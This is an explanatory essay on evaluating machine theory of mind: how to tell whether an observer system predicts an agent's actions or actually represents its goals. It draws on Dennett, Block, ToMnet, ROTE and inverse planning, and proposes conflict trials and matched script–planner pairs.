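# Predicting an Agent's Behavior and Understanding Its Goals: How to Tell Them Apart in Evaluations

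## What it means to predict an agent and to understand its goal

Goal inference means using an agent's actions to work out what it is trying to achieve. Psychologists study how early infants begin to do this, and AI researchers build systems meant to do it too, for instance to help a driverless car anticipate what a pedestrian will do. Researchers usually test such a system by showing it an agent's past actions, asking it to predict the next one and counting the correct answers. Many evaluators then treat a high score as a sign that the system understands what the agent wants.

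A toy case shows where that step can fail. A robot moves on a grid with a red block at the left edge and a blue block at the right. In every episode, it starts in the middle and moves to the red block. After a hundred episodes, a spectator could sum the robot up as "it goes left" or as "it wants the red block". Both summaries give the same correct prediction for each new episode until somebody swaps the blocks. Then the first predicts that the robot will go left, to the blue block, and the second predicts that it will go right, to the red one.

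The *observer* is the system under evaluation, which watches an agent and answers questions about it. The *observed agent* is the robot in this example, but it could also be an animal or a person. The agent's *policy* is its whole mapping from situations to actions, including situations it has never met. A *goal* is an outcome that an agent tends to bring about by changing its actions when circumstances change. A robot that goes left whichever block is there does not have the red block as its goal, even if it often ends up beside that block. *Prediction accuracy* is the share of the agent's actions that the observer predicts correctly. A *simple rule*, such as "It goes left", predicts actions from a surface regularity and represents no goal. An episode with the red block on the left is an *agreement trial*, because the simple rule and the goal predict the same move. An episode with the blocks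 swapped is a *conflict trial*, because the two predictions differ.

Suppose the robot is a *scripted agent*, one whose actions come from fixed, hand-written rules. If its script is "step left until you touch a block", an observer that takes the robot to want the red block is wrong but still gets a perfect score. If the script is instead "find the red cell and reduce your distance to it", the rules are just as fixed, but the robot follows the block if the block moves. This robot has a goal in a thin sense, though it may push forever against a wall in its way. Knowing that an agent follows a script therefore does not settle whether it has a goal. Whether the robot has the goal is also a separate question from whether the observer represents that goal, and agreement trials settle neither.

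People approach such cases with what psychologists call *theory of mind*, the ability to attribute goals, beliefs and other mental states to others and to reason from them. In *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, Cuzzolin (2026) criticizes AI researchers for pursuing a machine version without first defining it. He contrasts theory of mind with trajectory prediction, which forecasts where a body will move but cannot explain why. His criticism about missing definitions also applies to the word "understand".

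### Three readings of "understands the goal"

On the least demanding reading, which we can call the predictive reading, an observer understands an agent's goal if it predicts the agent's behavior well, however it arrives at its predictions. This is enough for some purposes. For example, steering a forklift around the robot in a shared aisle requires predicting which way the robot will turn, but not why. However, the predictive reading makes understanding depend on the test set. An observer that always predicts that the robot will go left could count as understanding it perfectly on Monday and hardly at all on Tuesday, after someone rearranges the blocks, even though the observer hasn't changed.

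On the goal-variable reading, the observer holds some internal quantity that stands for the outcome the agent is after. It sets that quantity from what it has watched and uses it to work out predictions in situations it has not watched. Write *h* for the history the observer has seen, *s* for a new situation, *a* for the next action and *g* for the goal. Any predictor whatever yields a probability p(a | s, h). A predictor with a goal variable gets there in two steps:

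p(a | s, h) = Σ_g p(g | h) · p(a | s, g)

The observer uses the history to weigh the candidate goals, then works out what an agent with each goal would do in the new layout. This two-step form is not enough unless the values of *g* are outcomes and the layout determines which action achieves them. If *g* could only be "left" or "right", the observer would be back to the simple rule. When *g* is "red block", the observer predicts that the agent will move left in one layout, right in another, and up and over when there is a wall.

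How robust must this be before the observer counts as representing a goal? Psychologists face a similar problem. Butterfill and Apperly distinguish tracking a mental state from representing it as such, much as an animal might track toxicity by its odor. For the robot's observer, "on the left" is the equivalent of the odor. Zawidzki, in his *Commentary on Butterfill and Apperly's "How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind?"*, suspects that the difference is one of degree, so that tracking gradually becomes representing as it works across a wider variety of tasks. If so, he notes, it is hard to design an experiment that separates the theory that young children merely track mental states from the theory that they represent them from the start.

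Under the remaining reading, the observer must compute as people do. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) describe the attribution of mental states as a mapping *f* from observed actions A to mental states M. They distinguish the claim that a model infers the same mental states as a person (M′ = M) from the stronger claim that it also gets from A to M by the same computation (f′ = f). A still stronger claim adds that this shared computation is theory-like, meaning that the observer has a model of how mental states produce actions and inverts it.

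Hu and colleagues give two examples of how a system can behave correctly without doing the computation that the behavior is supposed to indicate. In the mirror test, an animal or child with a red dot on its forehead looks in a mirror, and touching its own forehead counts as evidence that it recognizes itself. A robot built to raise an arm to its forehead whenever red appears in view can pass without recognizing itself. Similarly, a program that is supposed to multiply can improve its score without multiplying, by storing the right answer to each problem it gets wrong in a table. Hu and colleagues conclude that evaluations should target the computation.

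Matching the mental states people infer is already a stricter standard than most prediction tests apply, since an observer can answer "left" without naming any mental state. Matching people's computation is harder to define, because nobody has settled what that computation is. Hu and colleagues list inverting a theory, simulating the agent with one's own decision-making, and mapping visible features directly to mental attributes as possibilities. In discussing multiplication, they also allow that people may sometimes use lookup tables. An observer that copied people faithfully would copy these shortcuts too. A program that tried every route for every candidate goal would have an excellent goal variable, but it would not compute the way people do. For most evaluations that claim to measure an understanding of goals, the goal-variable reading seems the one worth testing.

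### Dennett on goals and prediction

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) makes the best-known case for tying goals to prediction. He distinguishes three ways to predict a thing's behavior. We take the physical stance when we predict from its physical makeup and the laws of physics. We take the design stance when we assume it will work as its maker intended, as we do with an alarm clock. We take the intentional stance when we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and what it ought to want, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett holds that having beliefs and desires just is being a system whose behavior is "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance.

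Dennett's claim that a goal is whatever makes prediction work is about the observed agent, and his own examples count against applying it to the observer. The claim therefore doesn't support the predictive reading, because it doesn't show that an observer that predicts an agent has found the agent's goal.

Dennett gives the example of the lectern in his lecture room. Suppose it believes that it is at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will not move. Dennett still does not count the lectern as a believer, because the attribution adds no predictive power. The beliefs and desires were chosen to fit what everyone already knew it would do. The same problem arises with a robot whose red block is always on the left. The rule "it goes left" already gives every correct prediction, so saying that the robot wants the red block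 does not improve the predictions.

*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* gives the related condition that a goal should unify behavior that no single mechanism covers. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many sensory inputs. No single chemical explanation covers exactly that range of behavior, but saying that the animal wants food unifies it. When the robot's script is "step left", one mechanism covers everything it does, so there is nothing for a goal to unify.

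Dennett uses a thermostat to illustrate the point about changed surroundings. A simple thermostat could just as well regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so very little about it is specific to heat. If we add the ability to see shivering occupants, some knowledge of geography and the means to buy its own fuel, the thermostat works in fewer and fewer settings, and it responds when it is moved to a new one.

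Dennett adapts an objection by Robert Nozick, imagining Martians who predict human behavior perfectly from physics alone, particle by particle. He argues that they would still miss something objective. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians can predict the exact motions of his fingers on the dial, but they miss the pattern unless they see that countless other motions would have placed the same order. Dennett also describes a prediction contest between a Martian and an Earthling. The Earthling overhears one side of a telephone call, in which a woman asks her husband to bring wine home for dinner with the boss, and predicts that within the hour a car will pull up with two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction from an enormous calculation. The two would score the same on that trial, even though the Martian, Dennett's own example of a perfect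 predictor, has not grasped what people want.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) offers a way to measure what the Martians overlook. He counts a pattern in data as real if some description of the data is more efficient than a verbatim listing. Suppose the robot runs a hundred episodes with known layouts. If nobody ever swaps the blocks, "always left" and "always toward red" both describe every move, and "always left" is if anything shorter. The goal description's advantage comes entirely from variety in the episodes. If somebody swaps the blocks in ten episodes chosen at random and the robot still goes to red every time, "always toward red" covers all hundred moves, but "always left" needs a list of ten exceptions. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten episodes out of a hundred, so the list takes about 44 bits. With fifty swaps it takes about 96 bits, barely less than the hundred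 needed to write out the moves one by one.

Dennett's view clearly requires success in varied cases, since his definition includes the word "voluminously" and the lectern fails that condition. He does not list success in counterfactual cases as a separate condition, but his stockbroker example is about what would have happened had the broker moved differently. In a footnote to the later paper, he also says that one can test the causal power of such a pattern by manipulating variables. A "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window draws a crowd more reliably in New York than in Tokyo, and changes in its lettering predict the size of the crowd less well than changes in what passers-by can understand from it. Swapping the blocks is the same procedure, which psychologists also use with infants.

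Dennett does accept that further trials may not settle every disagreement. Two interpreters of the same person might both predict well over the long run and still disagree on crucial cases, and he thinks there may be no deeper fact that makes one of them right.

### Block's lookup table

The standard counterexample to behavioral criteria of this kind comes from Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block criticizes a view of intelligence that grew out of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He first repairs the view as well as he can, so that a system is intelligent if it can sensibly keep up its side of a conversation, both for the remarks the judge makes and for any others the judge might have made instead. The second part of this condition matters because it makes counterfactual success part of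 the definition.

Block then describes a machine that relies on there being only finitely many typed conversations short enough to fit in an hour. A large team of programmers lists all those in which one party's contributions are sensible. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out its second line. The judge replies, the machine searches for conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on. The machine responds sensibly to anything the judge types. Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that all the intelligence on show belongs to the programmers.

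The same construction works for observers. A ten-by-ten grid with a robot and two blocks, no two in the same cell, has 100 × 99 × 98 = 970,200 layouts. An observer could store a table that lists the robot's next move for each layout. It would score perfectly, whether or not the blocks were swapped, without representing any goal. Adding conflict trials wouldn't lower its score, because the table already includes them. So requiring varied and counterfactual success resolves less of the disagreement between Dennett and Block than one might hope.

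The obvious objection is that the table would be too large. Block himself reports an estimate that an hour's test would require some 10^1500 conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that the machine need only be logically possible, since his opponents are offering an account of what intelligence is. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculates how long a test such a machine could physically handle. Speech carries roughly 17 bits a second and each additional bit doubles the size of the table, while storage grows only with the cube of the machine's radius. A memory the size of the universe, at the highest density imaginable, would cover about 37 seconds of conversation, or about 27 allowing for the time signals need to cross the machine. A machine one mile in radius that stores a terabit per cubic centimeter would cover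 less than six seconds.

That answer works well for conversation but poorly for toy grids, where a table of 970,200 rows fits on a phone. If each of the remaining 97 cells can also hold a wall, the count rises to about 10^35 layouts, too many for any table. So whether Block's machine could plausibly explain a test score depends on how many distinct cases the test world contains. Block also notes that people get bored and misread things, so a machine that only had to match human performance could use fewer stored conversations and some tricks. An observer that has memorized the common layouts and predicts "left" for the rest is a machine of this kind, and is more likely than one with the full table.

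Not everyone accepts that the conversation machine behaves as an intelligent being would. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to Block, argues that the machine's lack of intelligence lies in its linguistic behavior rather than in its inner processes. If that is right, an observer can in principle identify a lookup table from its behavior alone.

Block and Dennett disagree less about inner processes than their slogans suggest. Block records that Dennett, responding to an earlier version of Block's paper, proposed to count a system as intelligent only if it produces its sensible responses without an exponential explosion of search. Block calls this a surrender because it puts a condition on what happens inside the system. But Dennett already writes in his own essay that his criterion puts a severe constraint on the internal constitution of a genuine believer. He argues that a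 finite brain that copes with so many situations must use some compact and extendable principles of representation. The two still disagree about whether broad success amounts to having a mind or is only very good evidence of one. Evaluation designers can leave that question open, because on either view, an observer's success on a great many cases it could not have stored is a reason to believe that it uses a compact method.

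A compact method need not contain a goal, though. Block also imagines a computer that duplicates a person's behavior by simulating their particles or neurons, without an explosion of search. He thinks this computer arguably lacks intelligence too, but admits that his argument is incomplete. Similarly, an observer could run a copy of the robot's script and predict every move in every layout, including those with walls. To predict what the robot would do if it wanted the blue block, this observer would have to change the target, which it can do only if the script happens to store the target as a separate setting. An observer with a goal variable can change the value of *g* and compute the answer.

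### Which evidence bears on which reading

High accuracy on agreement trials supports only the predictive reading, and only for conditions like those of the test. High accuracy on conflict trials rules out the simple rule that those trials oppose. It begins to support the goal-variable reading when the layouts are new to the observer and differ in many ways at once. Hu and colleagues favor benchmarks like this, which train a model on an agent that saves effort by crossing a bridge and then test it on one that saves effort by going through a hole in a barrier. Even then, the model could succeed by using another regularity that fits both cases.

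Counterfactual questions ask what the agent would do if its goal, beliefs or surroundings were different. They test the goal variable more directly, because an observer that has only copied the policy has no ready way to answer the ones about goals. Examining the observer's internal states is more direct still. Researchers can look for a state that varies with the agent's goal, then alter it. If the observer's predictions for many layouts shift together toward the new goal, that is about the strongest evidence available for the goal-variable reading. Hu and colleagues warn that such work also relies on assumptions about which internal features count, and suggest taking the candidate variables (beliefs, desires, goals) from existing cognitive models.

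None of this shows that the observer computes as people do. To show that, we would also want the same cases to be hard for it and its mistakes to match people's, which requires data on human performance. Hu and colleagues describe a case where critics altered standard stories about false beliefs, for example by making a mislabeled bag transparent, and assumed that people would still answer correctly. When other researchers tested human participants on the altered stories, they also did worse than on the originals, though still better than the models.

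## Choosing which agents to observe

To grade an observer's answer about an agent's goal, the evaluator needs to know what that goal is, or that the agent has none. How much the evaluator can know depends on where the agent came from. In most evaluations, the observed agent is a scripted agent, a program that plans, a network trained by reinforcement learning, or a person.

### What the evaluator knows about each agent

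Researchers often write scripted agents as finite-state machines, which consist of a few internal states, an action for each state and rules for switching between states. A patrol robot might have the states "heading left" and "heading right" and switch whenever it meets a wall. The evaluator has the code and can run it in any layout to see exactly what the robot would do. This robot has no goal, but a script that moves toward the red block does, so the evaluator has to read each script before deciding what counts as a right answer.

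A planning agent searches possible sequences of actions for one that reaches a given outcome with the smallest total penalty. The designer specifies the outcome, usually as a reward function that scores each result and subtracts a penalty for each step, so the agent has a goal that the evaluator knows. The penalties also affect what the agent does. A planner that prefers red blocks but incurs a large penalty for every step will choose a blue block beside it over a distant red one, and an observer that has learned only its color preference will mispredict that choice.

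Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, strengthening whatever behavior earned reward. The evaluator knows the reward but can't assume it is the agent's goal, because the agent may have learned something that merely coincided with it. If the red block was always on the left during training, "go left" earned as much reward as "go to red". The agent may well have a goal, but the evaluator has to establish it by moving the blocks and watching the agent before asking any observer about it.

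People have goals, but the evaluator can't look them up. The evaluator can assign a participant a task and use it as the label for their goal, but the participant may misread the task, lose interest or do part of it by habit.

### ToMnet

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) tested one observer, a neural network called ToMnet, on random, planning and trained agents. In each round of training, ToMnet sees some of a new agent's past episodes and predicts what that agent will do in the current one. Over many rounds, it learns how agents in the population usually behave and how to distinguish them using little evidence.

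ToMnet has three parts. The character network turns each past episode into a short list of numbers and adds these lists together to form one summary of the agent. The mental-state network summarizes the current episode so far. The prediction network takes both summaries and the current layout. It outputs a probability for each possible next action, the chance that the agent will consume each object, and a map of the cells the agent is likely to visit. ToMnet is not given the agents' reward functions, and none of its parts is designed to represent a goal.

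In the first experiment, there were no goals to represent. Each agent had a fixed probability for each of five moves (up, down, left, right and stay) and used the same probabilities wherever it stood on an 11-by-11 grid. The researchers drew these probabilities from a distribution with a setting α. At α = 0.01 almost every agent makes one move nearly all the time, while at α = 3 agents mix their moves. The best possible prediction for such an agent comes from counting:

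p(a) = (n_a + α) / (N + 5α)

Here N is the number of past moves the observer has seen, and n_a is how many of them were move *a*. After a single move to the left, the optimal estimate of the probability that the next move will also be left is 1.01/1.05, or 96%, when α = 0.01, and 4/16, or 25%, when α = 3. ToMnet's estimates were close to optimal.

So ToMnet predicted these agents about as well as any observer could, although they had no goals. Its summaries sorted them by their most frequent move. This is a more careful version of the simple rule "it goes left", and for these agents it is also correct. People can still easily read a goal into them. The original paper gives the random agents no reward function, but a survey by Mao, Liu and colleagues (2023), *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind*, describes them as earning rewards for consuming objects.

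The next agents were planners that computed the best route exactly. Each grid held four objects, and each agent valued one of them at nearly 1 and the rest at nearly 0. Each step reduced the agent's reward by only 0.01, so reaching the favorite was worthwhile even by a long route. The researchers scattered the objects and walls at random, so a rule like "it goes left" was useless for predicting the agents. ToMnet predicted them well too, and when the researchers limited its summary of each agent to two numbers, the summaries clustered by favorite object. They did so even when ToMnet had been trained only to predict the next action. There are about 24 billion ways to place an agent and four objects on the grid, even before adding walls, so most layouts could not have appeared in training. This is much better evidence for a goal variable than anything in the first experiment, though the observer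 and the scoring had hardly changed.

Mao and colleagues cite the cognitive scientist Julian Jara-Ettinger's criticism that ToMnet needed 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old. An infant learning this way would need 175,000 labeled demonstrations a day.

In a further experiment, the researchers raised the penalty for each step to 0.5 for a fifth of the planners. With that penalty, a favorite object worth nearly 1 justifies a detour of less than two steps, so these agents mostly went to the nearest object. After watching an agent walk a long way to an orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would go for orange from anywhere in a new layout. After watching an agent take the nearest object, which was green, ToMnet predicted only that it would generally take something nearby next time. The weaker prediction was appropriate because an agent with a strong preference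 for green and an agent with a high step penalty would both have taken that object. If every planner in the population had had a low step penalty, training would not have pushed ToMnet to allow for the second explanation.

The agents trained by reinforcement learning show why a reward function makes a poor answer key. All of them earned reward for reaching a subgoal and then a preferred object. Some were blind, sensing only their own last move and last reward. A blind agent's reward function gave it a preferred object too, but its behavior couldn't reveal which, and ToMnet's summary of the agent showed no preference. An evaluator who took the reward function as the truth would have counted this as a failure. Other agents could see a five-by-five window but had no memory. ToMnet's summaries split these into two groups that the researchers had not known about. Although trained for reward, these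 agents explored by following something very close to a script, with one group keeping to the wall on its right and the other to the wall on its left.

Rabinowitz and colleagues also had ToMnet predict each trained agent's behavior using another agent's character summary. Its error in predicting which object the agent would consume rose from 0.14 to 0.78, compared with 0.36 for a version with no summaries, so the predictions clearly depended on the summaries. The error scores don't show whether the predictions shifted toward the other agent's favorite object, which would be more informative than the rise in error.

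The last experiments were about false beliefs. At the moment an agent reached the subgoal, the other objects sometimes changed places. The agent then headed back to where its favorite object had been unless it could see the change. ToMnet saw the whole grid but still predicted that distant changes would affect the agent less than near ones, even when its training had included no such changes. It somewhat overestimated the effect of the distant ones. A rule without beliefs explains part of this, since an observer can learn from ordinary episodes that agents don't react to things far away. But to predict that the agent returns to the old spot, ToMnet must also use where the object used to be, which is closer to tracking a belief. In a final version, the researchers trained the agents to report where they thought each object was. These reports supplied correct answers about the agents' beliefs,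 which nobody has for people, and the researchers trained ToMnet to predict the reports.

Rabinowitz and colleagues argue that people understand one another without knowing anything about each other's neurons, so models of other agents should be judged by "how much these models afford for tasks such as prediction and planning". This adds planning to the predictive reading and makes it more demanding, because an observer deciding whether to move the red block needs to know what the robot would do in either case. But Rabinowitz and colleagues scored only predictions in their experiments, and left building ToMnet into agents that act on its predictions for later work.

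### ROTE, an observer without a goal variable

In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) deliberately removed goals from the observer. They point out that when someone steps into a crosswalk, we can predict the next few seconds from a familiar routine without working out where the person is going. Their method, ROTE, looks for a short computer program that reproduces what the agent has done.

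ROTE first gives a language model the agent's recent observations and actions, sometimes after having it summarize them in words. The language model then writes 30 candidate programs in Python. ROTE weights each program λ by Bayes' rule:

p(λ | h) ∝ p(λ) · Π_i p(a_i | o_i, λ)

The prior p(λ) is the probability that the language model assigned to the program's text, which tends to favor short programs. Each program names one action for each observation o_i. ROTE gives that action probability 1 − ε and divides ε among the others, so that one slip by the agent doesn't eliminate a good program. If ε were 0.1, with six possible actions, every miss would cut a program's weight by a factor of 45 relative to a program that got the action right. ROTE replaces programs that fit very badly, runs the rest on the current situation and chooses the action with the most weight behind it:

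p(a | s, h) = Σ_λ p(λ | h) · p(a | s, λ)

This is the formula for an observer with a goal variable, but with a program λ in place of the goal *g*. A program may contain a line such as "move toward the nearest green block", but it doesn't have to. ROTE does not separate the agent's goal from its behavior.

The researchers hand-wrote ten agents for a grid with walls and colored blocks and called them all scripts. Six trace a pattern: clockwise, counterclockwise, left–right and up–down patrols, an L-shaped route and a snake-like sweep. One visits the green, blue and purple blocks in turn. The other three use A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. One of these carries blue blocks to other blue blocks, one carries green blocks to empty corners, and one tours the four corners while avoiding colored blocks. By the definition used here, the six that trace patterns have no goal and the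 three that use A* clearly do, so an average over all ten mixes agents that have goals with agents that don't.

Jha and colleagues compared ROTE with a language model that directly names the next action, a network trained to copy the agents, and the method of *AutoToM*. That method uses a language model to propose what an agent believes and wants, then applies inverse planning, which means inferring the goal that would make the observed actions sensible. They tested the methods on scripted agents, recordings of people acting out the scripts, and agents run by a language model that do chores in a household simulator. The table gives the highest accuracy that each of three methods reached with any of the three language models tested. The methods had to predict about ten actions in a row in the grid tests and one in the household test.

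| Behavior to predict | ROTE | Language model asked directly | AutoToM | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten scripted agents on the grid | 52% | 34% | 20% | 17% |
| People acting out the scripts | 33% | 18% | 16% | 17% |
| Household agents choosing a tool | 54% | 33% | 5% | 5% |

ROTE has a large lead over AutoToM, the method that infers goals and beliefs, but this is weak evidence about whether inferring goals helps prediction. AutoToM did about as well as random guessing in all three tests. With two of the three language models it scored exactly zero everywhere, which is worse than guessing and looks more like a software failure than repeated wrong inferences about goals. The language models were also small even for 2025, at 8 to 16 billion parameters, and six of the ten scripted agents had no goal to infer.

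People took part in three studies. In one, ten participants acted out each script as they understood it, without seeing the code. In the other two, 25 people watched 20 steps of a human player or a scripted agent and predicted the next five actions. ROTE's accuracy on the scripted agents was not significantly below theirs (p = 0.31 for one step and 0.17 for several), and the paper also reports human-level accuracy on human players. With so few predictors, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two scores are equal. The participants also saw three extra episodes of each agent that ROTE did not, which gave them an advantage.

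The breakdown by task is more informative than the averages, which were similar for ROTE and people. ROTE was better at predicting players who were following repetitive rules such as "move up if possible, otherwise down". People were much better on the clockwise patrol and on tasks where there was a goal to understand, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. The authors caution that this division doesn't explain all of the variation.

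After observing a scripted agent for 20 steps in one layout, ROTE also predicted the agent's next ten actions in another layout without revising the weights. It lost some accuracy but still beat the other methods, which shows that its programs weren't tied to particular cells. The paper's example is a counterclockwise patrol, though, and a correct patrol rule transfers just as well as a correct goal.

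Jha and colleagues tested whether ROTE was merely picking up repetition by measuring how often each agent returned to a state or repeated an action, then correlating this with ROTE's accuracy. The correlations were 0.303 for states and 0.064 for actions. They called both extremely low and concluded that ROTE learns the underlying policy rather than exploiting simple regularities in the data. The correlation for actions makes it unlikely that ROTE succeeds mainly by predicting that an agent will repeat its last action. The correlation for states is modest but not negligible, as it corresponds to about 9% of the variation in accuracy.

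The check misses regularities that involve little literal repetition. For example, the snake-like sweep keeps entering new cells, but the rule "go straight until you hit a wall, then step down and turn back" predicts it perfectly. A correlation also can't show how well such a rule would have scored on its own. For the six pattern agents, exploiting a simple regularity is the same as learning the underlying policy, because the policy is a simple regularity. ROTE may have learned these policies fully, but that wouldn't tell us whether it can represent a goal.

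The paper's examples are a reason to look at the programs as well as the scores. In one, the language model described a patrolling agent as exploring at random. In another, a program for the household simulator picks its tool largely by checking which tools are available, in a fixed order. Such a program can earn points because the test scores only the choice among 19 tools, not what the agent does with them. ROTE's programs can at least be inspected this way, unlike ToMnet's lists of numbers.

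Jha and colleagues acknowledge that they predict only actions, but they suggest that this may matter less than it seems. If a belief is a disposition to act, as the philosophers Frank Ramsey and Gilbert Ryle held in different ways, then inferring an agent's internal states and the rules for moving between them would amount to inferring its beliefs. But dispositions include what the agent would do in situations that never came up, and ROTE fits its programs to about 20 steps. A belief also leads to different actions when combined with different goals. If you think the wine is in the cellar, you go down when you want wine but not otherwise. A program with the state "heading down" predicts the trip but doesn't show which part of the program would change if you stopped wanting wine. An observer with the right program for every situation and every goal would overcome both problems, but the experiments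 don't test for that.

The authors don't claim that scripts suit every agent. They report that when they forced the programs into a strict finite-state form, accuracy held up for the scripted agents but fell significantly for the household agents. They suggest that inverse planning may work better for the household agents.

### When people see a script

People don't look for goals everywhere. Ullman and Bass argue in *The Detection of Automatic Behavior in Other People* (2024) that when a barista asks whether you want milk, you probably won't wonder about the barista's desires, because the question sounds scripted. They surveyed 2,962 people in the United States about their interactions over the past week, and 45% said that the other person had behaved automatically in most of them. In a second study, 1,566 people watched short clips of speakers and each rated them on one of five qualities,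 including how automatic their behavior seemed. When the researchers randomly split the raters of automatic behavior in half, the two halves' average ratings of the clips correlated at 0.94. These raters took under six seconds to answer after a clip ended. Their ratings were unrelated to how engaging, convincing or likable other people found the speakers.

These studies measure whether someone seems scripted, not whether they are. Ullman and Bass also discuss an objection, relevant to labeling agents, that the barista may be following the script in order to do the job well, and so have a goal. They reply that this adds mental states the explanation doesn't need. They also distinguish what drives the barista from what the customer thinks about, and doubt that the customer considers the barista's intentions at all. Evaluators should likewise record what drives the agent in the answer key and,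 if people are the standard of comparison, record people's judgments separately.

In *People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior* (Bigelow and Ullman, 2025), participants compared two programs that each steered a robot through the same maze. In the most relevant pairs, the robots behaved alike on the maze shown, but one program could solve many more mazes than the other. In both experiments, participants chose the more general program as "better" 62% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The preference was modest even though participants could read the code and didn't have to infer the difference from behavior. For an evaluation designer, the most useful part is how the researchers made the materials for the second experiment. They generated hundreds of thousands of small programs and searched for pairs that matched on two measures and differed on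 a third. The same kind of search can find a script and a planner that look alike.

### Mixing agents so that a score can be interpreted

A test set should include agents with no goal, and the observer should be able to answer that there is none. Otherwise, an observer that attributes a goal to every agent loses no points for doing so. The set also needs planners in varied layouts, because an observer that assumes every agent follows a script does well on agents that patrol a fixed route. The evaluator can add trained agents after moving the objects around and confirming what each one follows. With human players, the evaluator can use Jha and colleagues' method and assign the behavior, asking one participant to walk to the left wall and another to fetch the red block.

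The evaluator should then report a score for each kind of agent. Suppose that 60% of the agents are patrols and 40% are planners. An observer that predicts 95% of the patrols' moves and 40% of the planners' moves scores 73% overall. A second observer that predicts 65% of the patrols' moves and 85% of the planners' moves gets the same overall score, but only the second has shown much sign of tracking the agents' goals.

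Even with separate scores, an observer can tell planners from patrols by their grids alone if the planners' grids are full of blocks and the patrols' are empty. Matched pairs prevent this. Each pair consists of a script and a planner that behave identically in the first episodes the observer sees and differently in later ones. In the simplest pair, based on the opening example, one version of the robot steps left and the other plans a route to the red block, and both start in layouts where red is on the left. Jha and colleagues' ten agents include a near match. Their clockwise patrol and corner-touring planner walk the same circuit along an empty border, but when a blue block is on the border, the patrol goes straight on and the planner steps around it.

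If the observer has seen only episodes in which the script and the planner behave alike, it has no evidence about which one it is watching. If both are equally common, it should give each a probability of one half. A confident prediction at that point is a guess, even if it turns out to be right, though it may still be useful for showing what the observer assumes by default.

Before testing the observer on new layouts, the evaluator should therefore add an episode in which the two agents behave differently. Suppose each version of the robot makes the wrong first move one time in ten. If someone swaps the blocks and the robot goes right, to red, that move is nine times as likely from the planner as from the script. The observer's probability that it is watching the planner should rise from 50% to 90%, and a second such episode should raise it to about 99%. If the robot goes left instead, the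 observer's probability for the script should rise by the same amount. An observer that updates correctly in both cases, and then correctly predicts each robot in new layouts, is responding to evidence about whether this particular robot follows the block.

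## What behavior alone can reveal about a goal

An observer can weigh one goal against another in the same way that it weighs a script against a planner. Inverse planning, the approach that AutoToM uses, does this with Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The prior, P(goal), is the probability the observer gave the goal before seeing the actions. The likelihood, P(actions | goal), is the probability of the actions if the agent had that goal. The observer multiplies the two for each candidate goal and rescales the products to add up to 1, which gives the posterior.

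To calculate the likelihood, the observer needs a model of how an agent with a given goal would act. Researchers usually allow for slips by assuming that the agent is *noisily rational*, which means that it takes better actions more often but not always:

P(a | s, g) = exp(β·Q_g(s, a)) / Σ_a′ exp(β·Q_g(s, a′))

Q_g(s, a) is the total reward that an agent with goal *g* can expect if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and acts as well as possible afterwards. The number β sets how reliably the agent chooses the best action. The agent chooses at random when β = 0 and almost always takes the best action when β is large.

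Suppose an office has its coffee machine and printer in the same room, at the north end of a corridor, and a camera covers only the corridor. Anna leaves her desk, halfway along, and can step north or south. Each step reduces her reward by 1, so a step south reduces it by 2 in all, because she has to walk back. With β = 1, she steps north with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 88%, whether she wants coffee or a printout. If the observer starts at 50% for each goal, it is still at 50% after a hundred such walks. It can predict her steps with 88% accuracy but has learned nothing about which goal she has. If it starts at 70% for coffee, it stays at 70%, and any success in naming her goal comes from the prior.

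Now somebody moves the printer to the south end. A step north has a probability of 88% if Anna wants coffee and 12% if she wants the printer, so one step raises the observer's probability that she wants coffee from 50% to 88%, and a second raises it to 98%. The strength of this evidence depends on β. If Anna were much more erratic, with β = 0.1, the first step would raise the probability to only 55%.

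### One policy, many reward functions

The corridor example has two candidate goals, but in *inverse reinforcement learning* the observer has to infer a whole reward function, which leaves far more candidates. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal and found that there are usually many. This problem, which they called degeneracy, arises even when the observer knows the complete policy and knows that the agent plans perfectly.

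Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition for rewards that depend only on the agent's state. A policy π is optimal for the reward R exactly when, for every action *a*,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R lists the reward for each state. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. P_π and P_a are tables of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state, under the policy and under action *a*. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the long-run value of each state to an agent that keeps following the policy. The condition holds when the agent could never gain by taking action *a* once and then returning to the policy.

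These inequalities define a region of possible reward functions. The region always includes R = 0, because all policies are equally good when nothing is rewarded. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function for which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule gives a definite answer, but the behavior fits the rejected candidates just as well.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Adding the same amount to every state's reward, or multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, never changes what an agent should do. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability and compare it to counting in cents instead of dollars. They also count the zero reward as a case of it, since no number of experiments can rule it out.

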